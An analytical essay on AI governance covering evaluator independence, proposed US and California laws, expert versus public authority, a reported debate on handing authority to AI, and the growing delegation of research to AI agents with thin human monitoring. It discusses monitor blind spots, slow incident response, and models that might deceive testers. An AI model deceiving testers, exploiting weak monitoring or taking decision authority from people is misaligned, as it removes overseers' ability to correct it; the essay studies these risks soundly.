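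In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few people, Anthropic can take away whatever authority METR has, and METR is too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges thinks that rules like those for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw from assessing Anthropic.

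These ties are more likely to lead METR to make the same mistakes as Anthropic than to make it dishonest, since a dishonest evaluator probably wouldn't have publicized them. The two organizations may share assumptions that an evaluator such as Accenture or a government laboratory would question.

Gyges is clearly right about the evaluators' authority. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the AI companies can ask their evaluators to leave, which a bank can't do with its supervisors. An evaluator's main power at the two companies is to publish. Publishing has some effect, since METR's November report led to calls for new laws on AI systems that help to build better ones. Transluce can also influence OpenAI more directly, because its full, unredacted findings go to the company's Safety and Security Committee, which has the expertise to understand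 them and the power to act on them.

### California's experts and three bills in Congress

In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on frontier AI safety and asked a group of experts for advice instead. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a mathematician and computer scientist at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the former judge who later joined Anthropic. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, from June 2025, recommended more openness about safety, protection for whistleblowers, incident reporting, and checks by outside evaluators. It did not endorse any particular bill.

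The group had plenty of expertise but no vote on legislation. Three months later, the state passed Senate Bill 53, which covers openness, whistleblowers and incident reports. The experts clearly influenced the law, but legislators chose which of their ideas to keep. Legislators also removed a requirement in an earlier version for large developers to hire independent auditors from 2030, so evaluators in California still need a company's permission to do their work.

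Three proposals in Congress would give the federal government some of the power that California left out. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None had become law by 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*.

| Proposal | Sponsor | What it would add | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
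| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | A regulator that can block dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Approval before a company releases an advanced model | Slow or careless approvals if the regulator lacks skilled staff |
| SAFE AI Act | A discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for harm that models cause, and possible limits on how fast abilities grow | Most of it would take 18 months to start |

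The SAFE AI Act would do the most to combine expertise with authority. Its evaluators would work inside the companies, as METR's do, but a developer couldn't dismiss them after an unfavourable report. The 18-month wait is a serious drawback, because companies will probably release several more generations of models in that time.

The MONITOR Act would put the most pressure on the regulator's staff. A developer would have to wait for the regulator's decision before every advanced release, and would complain about each week of delay. Officials who couldn't follow the evidence might refuse too often out of caution, or approve whatever the company recommended in its own report. Under the FRONTIER Act, a regulator without binding standards would have to decide case by case what counts as dangerous, which takes even more judgement.

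All three would also need money. Suppose the government placed six evaluators, the number METR has at Anthropic, at each of five companies. If each evaluator cost $300,000 a year, including equipment and support, the 30 would cost $9 million a year, nearly the whole budget of the present centre. They would also need colleagues to build tests, investigate incidents and argue with the companies' lawyers, so a serious regulator would cost several times that, though still far less than training a frontier model.

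Putting the regulator in the Commerce Department risks its being used for political ends. The secretary is a political appointee, and Lutnick signed the June order against a company that several of the president's advisers had attacked in public. A regulator with its own published standards, a director whom the president could not easily dismiss, and a duty to explain its decisions would be harder to use against an unpopular company or for a popular one to get round.

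### People who change sides

Many of the people best able to check a frontier developer have worked for one. Irving went from OpenAI and Google DeepMind to the British institute, and Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR. Former employees know which records a company keeps and which safeguards its engineers can build. Someone who has watched engineers switch off a monitoring system to meet a deadline will ask about that first, while a career official might not know it was possible.

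People also move from government to AI companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American centre under its original name, joined Anthropic in 2025. Rishi Sunak, who set up the British institute as prime minister, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft the same year. Such hires help companies understand governments and may lead them to take public concerns more seriously. But the public loses skills it paid to develop, and the companies learn how their regulators think.

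Like Anthropic's trustees, a government tester who hopes for a job at the company has a reason not to annoy it. Testers who used to work there may also go easy on old friends, or be unusually harsh if they left angry. Nothing suggests that Kelly or Sunak favoured Anthropic while in office. But bias from a conflict of interest rarely leaves evidence, so most professions have rules about conflicts instead of trying to detect bias afterwards.

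Strict rules can exclude some of the few people who have the skills. Paul Christiano's withdrawal from model evaluations at the American centre was the right decision, but it deprived a small office of the help of one of the world's most experienced evaluators. The White House has been losing people too. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported in June that Sriram Krishnan, one of the main writers of its AI policy, and a senior adviser on cyber policy were both about to leave.

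Banning people from industry would therefore leave governments with honest testers who couldn't do the job. Governments would do better to hire people from industry, keep them away from their former employer's models for a year or two, and make them sell any shares they own in AI companies. When these testers leave, they could wait six months before joining a company they had tested. Few people can afford half a year without pay, so the government would have to keep paying them. If ten testers on salaries of $200,000 left each year, this would cost $1 million a year, a tenth of the American centre's budget.

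## Should experts decide, or the public, or AI systems?

Even a regulator with excellent, honest testers would have to decide how much risk other people should bear from a new model. Knowing more about the risk might give someone the right to make that decision, or it might only make them a good adviser. Philosophers have argued about this since ancient Athens, mostly using ships, doctors and juries as examples.

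### From Plato's ship to Jason Brennan

In the *Republic*, Plato compares a democratic city to a ship. The owner is big and strong, but short-sighted, a little deaf and ignorant of sailing. The sailors fight over the helm although none has learned navigation, and they call the one man who studies the stars and winds a useless stargazer. Plato thinks the ship needs that man at the helm, and that a city likewise needs rulers who know what is good for it.

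The American philosopher Jason Brennan defends a modern version, which he calls epistocracy, in *Against Democracy* (2016). He starts from juries. If a jury convicts someone without listening to the evidence, nobody should enforce the verdict. Brennan thinks badly informed voters treat their fellow citizens in much the same way. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some political decisions can seriously harm people who never agreed to them.
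2. People have a right to competent, good-faith decisions in such cases.
3. Most voters know too little to decide competently, while some people know a good deal more.
4. So if giving more power to the better informed would lead to better decisions, they should have it.

Brennan suggests milder arrangements than rule by philosopher kings, which he doesn't want. Examples are extra votes for people who pass a test of basic political knowledge, or a council of such people that could veto laws but not pass them. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has a similar power to halt a release. Brennan judges political systems by their results, so evidence that experts decide badly, such as the bank studies, would count against his proposals.

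### "What makes you boss?"

David Estlund, another American philosopher, accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at recognising them. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he denies that this ability gives them any right to rule. He replies to the would-be expert ruler, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" For example, a dietitian may know exactly what her neighbour should eat, but that doesn't give her the right to control his diet.

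Estlund holds that power over people who haven't agreed to it needs a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept. Expert rule fails this test because people can reasonably disagree about who the experts are. If university graduates had extra votes, for example, they would differ from other voters in class and race as well as in knowledge. Statisticians could correct for the known differences, but graduates might also share biases that nobody had noticed.

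Brennan can reply that many reasonable people don't want ignorant voters as their boss either. Estlund answers that equal votes don't require anyone to accept that other people are better judges than they are. But he doesn't think equality is enough, since tossing a coin would also treat everyone equally. He prefers democracy partly because it is more likely than a coin toss to find a good answer.

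In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), the Yale political scientist Robert Dahl made a more practical case against rule by an expert minority, which he called guardianship. He had already written a book about the control of nuclear weapons, which seemed to be the strongest example in favour of guardianship because few citizens understood the subject. Dahl argued that guardians would need technical knowledge, moral judgement and the will to serve everyone, and that technical training provides only the first. Most specialists also know only one part of a large problem. And guardians who don't need people's votes have little reason to find out what those people want.

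Dahl did not object to relying on experts. A patient who follows her doctor's advice can still refuse an operation or find another doctor, whereas guardianship would be more like giving the doctor permanent power over her body.

### An acceptable risk from a new model

Suppose a new model would save about 50 lives in its first year by speeding up medical research, but a criminal might use it in an attack that kills 1,000 people. If every life counts equally and nothing else matters, the company should release the model as long as the chance of an attack is below 5 per cent. Experts' estimates of that chance range from 0.01 to 10 per cent, so the expected number of deaths is between 0.1 and 100.

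Brennan's argument works best for estimating the risk. A national vote on whether the chance is 1 or 10 per cent would be silly, since most voters would be guessing. But his demand for competence and good faith applies to the company too. Experts whose estimates differ by a factor of 1,000 haven't shown that they can estimate this risk competently, and a company that expects to earn billions from the model has a strong incentive to believe the lowest figure.

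Estlund's objection applies as soon as someone chooses the experts. In Field's survey, AI researchers fell into two camps with very different views of the danger, so whoever picks the panel can strongly influence its answer. Even if the panel were right, someone who might die in the attack could ask who gave it permission to accept that risk on his behalf. Companies routinely sell products without a public vote, but bad bread, for example, mostly harms people who chose to buy it, whereas the attack could kill people who had never used the model.

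Dahl's argument is most useful for the 5 per cent threshold. Setting the threshold there assumes that a patient saved counts the same as a bystander killed, and that a fairly reliable benefit counts the same as a gamble. Many people would reject at least one of these assumptions. A philosopher could help them see what their views imply, but no training qualifies anyone to choose the threshold for everybody else. Researchers therefore have a good claim to estimate the chance of an attack, but not to decide what chance is acceptable.

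Voting would also leave out some of the people affected. American voters might accept a risk that fell largely on people in Kenya, who would have no more say than if Sam Altman had decided.

### Experts for the facts, legislators for the limits

Britain divides the work roughly this way on climate change. An independent committee of scientists and economists recommends a cap on emissions for each five-year period, ministers propose a cap, and Parliament votes on it. In 1986, the American nuclear regulator set a goal that a reactor should add no more than 0.1 per cent to its neighbours' existing risk of dying in an accident. The president nominates the regulator's commissioners, and the Senate confirms them.

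Congress could set a limit for AI in the same form, such as a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that a model causes a catastrophe, but nobody could tell whether a model met it. Engineers can estimate a reactor's risk by combining the failure rates of its pumps and valves. They have no comparable method for a model that might deceive its testers or be used by a clever criminal.

Legislators would probably do better to set limits on things that testers can observe. For instance, they might forbid the public release of any model that can break into a well-protected network unaided, unless its safeguards withstand a month of attacks by skilled outsiders. This still wouldn't separate facts from values completely, because choosing a month instead of a week means weighing safety against delay. If a law leaves that choice to officials, as some bills in Congress might, unelected experts will set part of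 the limit.

### Can ordinary people handle a technical question?

Dahl suggested that about a thousand citizens, chosen by lot, spend perhaps a year on one issue with scholars advising them. Ireland tried something similar on a smaller scale. Starting in 2016, a judge and 99 randomly chosen citizens considered several questions, including the country's near-total ban on abortion. They heard from doctors, lawyers and campaigners over several weekends, and 64 per cent then voted to allow abortion for any reason. A referendum followed in 2018, and 66 per cent of voters chose to remove the ban from the constitution.

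The Irish assembly shows that ordinary people can work through a difficult subject and reach a view that the wider public will accept. AI may be harder for them because experts disagree about the facts as well as the morality, whereas the medical facts about abortion were fairly clear and people disagreed mainly about morality. The organisers would have to invite both researchers who believe people can always switch AI off and researchers who don't, because an assembly that heard from only one side would probably reach a different conclusion from one that heard only from the other.

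A government can also ignore a citizens' assembly, and a company has even less obligation to listen to one. France's climate convention brought together 150 citizens, and Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on their proposals "without filter", but his government later weakened or dropped many of them.

### A thousand Americans write rules for Claude

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran one of the best-documented experiments in public input on AI. Anthropic was already training its models with a "constitution", a list of principles written by its staff that a model uses to criticise and improve its own answers. The two organisations asked members of the public to write another list, and Saffron Huang, Divya Siddarth and colleagues describe the results in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024).

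About 1,000 American adults took part, chosen to resemble the population in age, sex, income and region. They used an online platform called Polis to vote on short statements about how an AI should behave and to add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. The platform grouped people by how they voted, and the researchers kept statements that had strong support across the groups. The researchers then removed duplicates and rewrote the rest as principles for training.

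About half of the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's. It put more emphasis on objective, impartial answers and on making AI accessible, and it tended to describe good behaviour rather than forbid bad behaviour. The researchers trained one model on each constitution. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the public's model showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, such as age and disability.

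Anthropic made a small change as a result. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, it added a principle from the exercise that encouraged respect for disability rights, but it didn't replace its own constitution with the public's. Anthropic had chosen the question, the platform and the method of turning statements into principles, and was free to ignore the result. It also asked how a chatbot should behave, which is much easier to discuss in short statements than whether the company should build a more dangerous model.

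### What the public and the experts want

In opinion polls, Americans favour more caution than the companies have shown. Austin cites a 2026 Wall Street Journal poll in which 57 per cent of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation of AI, and 63 per cent favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction to allow time for safeguards.

The 63 per cent is hard to interpret because it covers both data centres and models, and some people may care much more about the data centres. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 57 per cent opposed a data centre in their own community and 77 per cent worried that such centres would raise electricity costs. The poll in which 86 per cent supported independent safety standards is clearer, because its wording mentioned a drawback, "even if it slows down AI development".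 But people can support independent standards and still let experts write them. None of these figures shows that people want to make the technical decisions themselves.

Experts and the public have also disagreed about which institutions to trust. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a 2019 survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. Of the 3,030 people contacted, 524 answered at least part of the survey. Respondents rated how much they trusted various organisations to shape advanced AI "in the best interests of the public", from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal). The paper compares some of their answers with those from a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults, which asked similar but not identical questions.

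| Institution | Researchers, 2019 | US public, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 1.98 | Not given here |
| United Nations | 1.74 | 1.06 |
| US military | 0.73 (researchers working in the US) | 1.56 |

The researchers gave their highest ratings, above 2, to scientific associations and international research organisations, which are made up largely of people like them. They would have chosen very different organisations to oversee AI than the public would have. This supports Estlund's worry that experts may bring their own politics to such decisions. But the survey is now mainly of historical interest. At the time, OpenAI, which the researchers trusted more than most companies, had only just stopped being a pure non-profit, and ChatGPT had not been released.

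The Pew Research Center published a newer comparison, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In 2024 it surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts, whom it found mainly through AI conference programmes.

| View | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| More worried that government won't go far enough in regulating AI than that it will go too far | 58% | 56% |
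| Little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly | 59% | 55% |
| Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI effectively | 62% | 53% |

The experts were far more hopeful about AI than the public, but they wanted regulation about as much. So an expert panel and a citizens' assembly might well agree that the rules should be stricter, even if they disagreed about how much there is to gain from AI. Neither the experts nor the public had much faith in the companies or the government, which make the decisions.

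### Should the AI be the captain?

If Plato is right that the best navigator should steer, that navigator could be an AI system. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. People who hold this view often argue that once statistics show self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less. By the same reasoning, it could become irrational or even unethical to refuse control to an AI that was plainly better at curing diseases or preventing disasters.

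Mills connected this view with Dario Amodei, who had argued in a February 2026 interview that people would want to leave "life-critical" decisions to AI. In a 2024 essay, Amodei described one possible economy in which AI systems would distribute resources according to what they thought worth rewarding in people, perhaps based on human values. But he had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

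Other AI leaders were already attacking the idea, without naming Anthropic. After Anthropic announced a major mathematical breakthrough, Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that people shouldn't accept a "handover" of society to AI. Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Mills that it was extremely common for people who work on AI safety to expect a handover, though not all of them welcomed it.

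Amodei replied the same day. According to Castro, he called the suggestion that he wanted to surrender human free will "absurd", and wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He compared rule by AI to autocracy, which he said would be wrong even if it were more efficient. This is close to Estlund's position, since Amodei grants that the machine might be correct but denies that it should be boss. He said the report confused letting AI govern society with letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its reporting, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that his reply didn't address his earlier remarks.

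Most of those remarks fit the distinction reasonably well. Someone can want AI to drive every ambulance and still want elected people to write the traffic laws. Amodei's essay on distributing resources is harder to fit, because deciding who gets what is a large part of government. He presented the idea as one possibility, though, rather than a plan.

The self-driving argument also proves less than its supporters suggest. Self-driving cars can be judged by their crashes over millions of journeys, because everyone agrees that fewer crashes are better. But governments also have to decide some questions, such as the 5 per cent threshold, where people disagree about what counts as a good answer, so no statistics could show that an AI had answered them better than voters.

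Amodei accused rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", meaning they praised human control while building much the same products as Anthropic. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed, as Constantin reported in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (2026). Amodei has a point, but all these executives were speaking during a public backlash against AI, and he had as much reason as the others to sound reassuring. What their companies already let AI do is better evidence than their statements.

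### How much have the companies handed over?

The distinction between a task and a decision is hardest to maintain inside an AI company. Training the next model is a task, but choosing what to train it for is a decision that may affect millions of people. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), published by Apollo Research in November, examines how much of this work the companies have delegated to AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves. It treats doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions separately.

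AI agents now do most of the coding. At Anthropic, Claude writes more than 90 per cent of the code in the company's software. Agents "led" 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. An agent leads a task when it completes most of it from a general request while people supervise, correct and approve the results.

People review very little of what the agents do. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and staff read about 50 of them. Since the monitors flag only one or two records in every thousand, people see roughly one in every one to two million. The monitors are supposed to pick out the worst cases, since nobody could read everything. When OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to solve a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow, the agents produced so much text that one person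 would need at least 3,500 years to read it full-time. But this arrangement relies on the monitors, which may have the same blind spots as the agents.

Companies have delegated decisions to AI less than any other part of the work. Pistillo and colleagues find that senior people still make the important decisions about whether to go ahead. They write in their summary that safety assessments and decisions to deploy models are increasingly passing to AI agents, but their own evidence doesn't support this. The 26 per cent figure covers work that people approve, so it doesn't show that an agent has approved a release. The change so far is in who directs research. In one Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment, and people chose only the general aim.

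People at Google DeepMind still seem to be closely involved. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of the company's AI research as a whole, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The remaining 12 per cent can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 26 per cent, because Google's figure counts code changes and Anthropic's covers many kinds of research and development tasks.

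A month later, DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He may have been describing newer models, or using the term for any help AI gives the scientists who build its successors. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes specialists' disagreement about what such help will lead to. Some expect full automation and a loss of human understanding, while others see only further use of ordinary research tools.

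Companies have a strong incentive to hand more over to AI. If a project would take people 100 days and AI does its share almost instantly, the project goes twice as fast when people keep 50 days of the work, ten times as fast when they keep ten, and a hundred times as fast when they keep one. Handing over the last few decisions therefore adds far more speed than handing over the first half of the work. Anthropic reports that Claude's sessions spend about 80 per cent of their time waiting for a person. A company that insists on careful human approval could fall behind one that doesn't, even if both chief executives believe in human control.

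### Why supervisors lose their skill

Dahl's patient can take back control because she can eventually tell that the treatment isn't working. People who delegate decisions to AI may gradually lose that ability. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants. Automation leaves the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over requires more skill than routine work, but the operator is out of practice because she no longer does the routine work.

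Some evidence from medicine suggests that experts may lose skill when they rely on AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres who began using AI to help them spot growths in the bowel. Before then, the doctors found growths in 28.4 per cent of examinations. Within a few months of starting to use AI, they found them in only 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without it. The study wasn't a randomised experiment, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload may explain part of the fall.

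Supervising AI research gives people even less chance to learn, because it rarely provides the quick, clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein think intuition needs. If a manager reviews 50 of an AI's proposals a week and one in 1,000 has a serious flaw, she will get a flawed one about once every 20 weeks. If she misses the flaw, she may not find out until much later, if ever. After a year of approving good proposals, she will probably read them less carefully, but her record will look excellent whether or not she does.

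Some staff may never acquire the skill. Many of today's experts learned to recognise a bad experiment by doing routine technical work, and safety organisations already expect to hire fewer juniors for it. Pistillo and colleagues add that oversight becomes harder as the delegated work becomes more abstract. Checking whether a program runs is much easier than noticing that an AI has chosen a research direction that will make future models harder to monitor. They also quote a frontier developer's warning that teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

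Supervision can be too slow even if the supervisors are skilled. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the run. If a larger incident produced 5,000 flags and staff could still handle only 50 a week, they would need almost two years to clear them. A company would surely assign more people in an emergency, but it could do so only if it still employed enough people who understood the work.

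Pistillo and colleagues propose testing the supervisors by mixing flawed proposals in with real ones and counting how many of the flawed ones they reject. American airports similarly test luggage screeners by projecting images of weapons onto their screens. Such tests would also give supervisors practice and prompt feedback, which they would otherwise rarely get. The tests wouldn't teach anyone to do the research, so companies might also need people to run some experiments without AI, much as American aviation officials have encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand. Running experiments this way would slow a company down, and it would have to trust its rivals to do the same.
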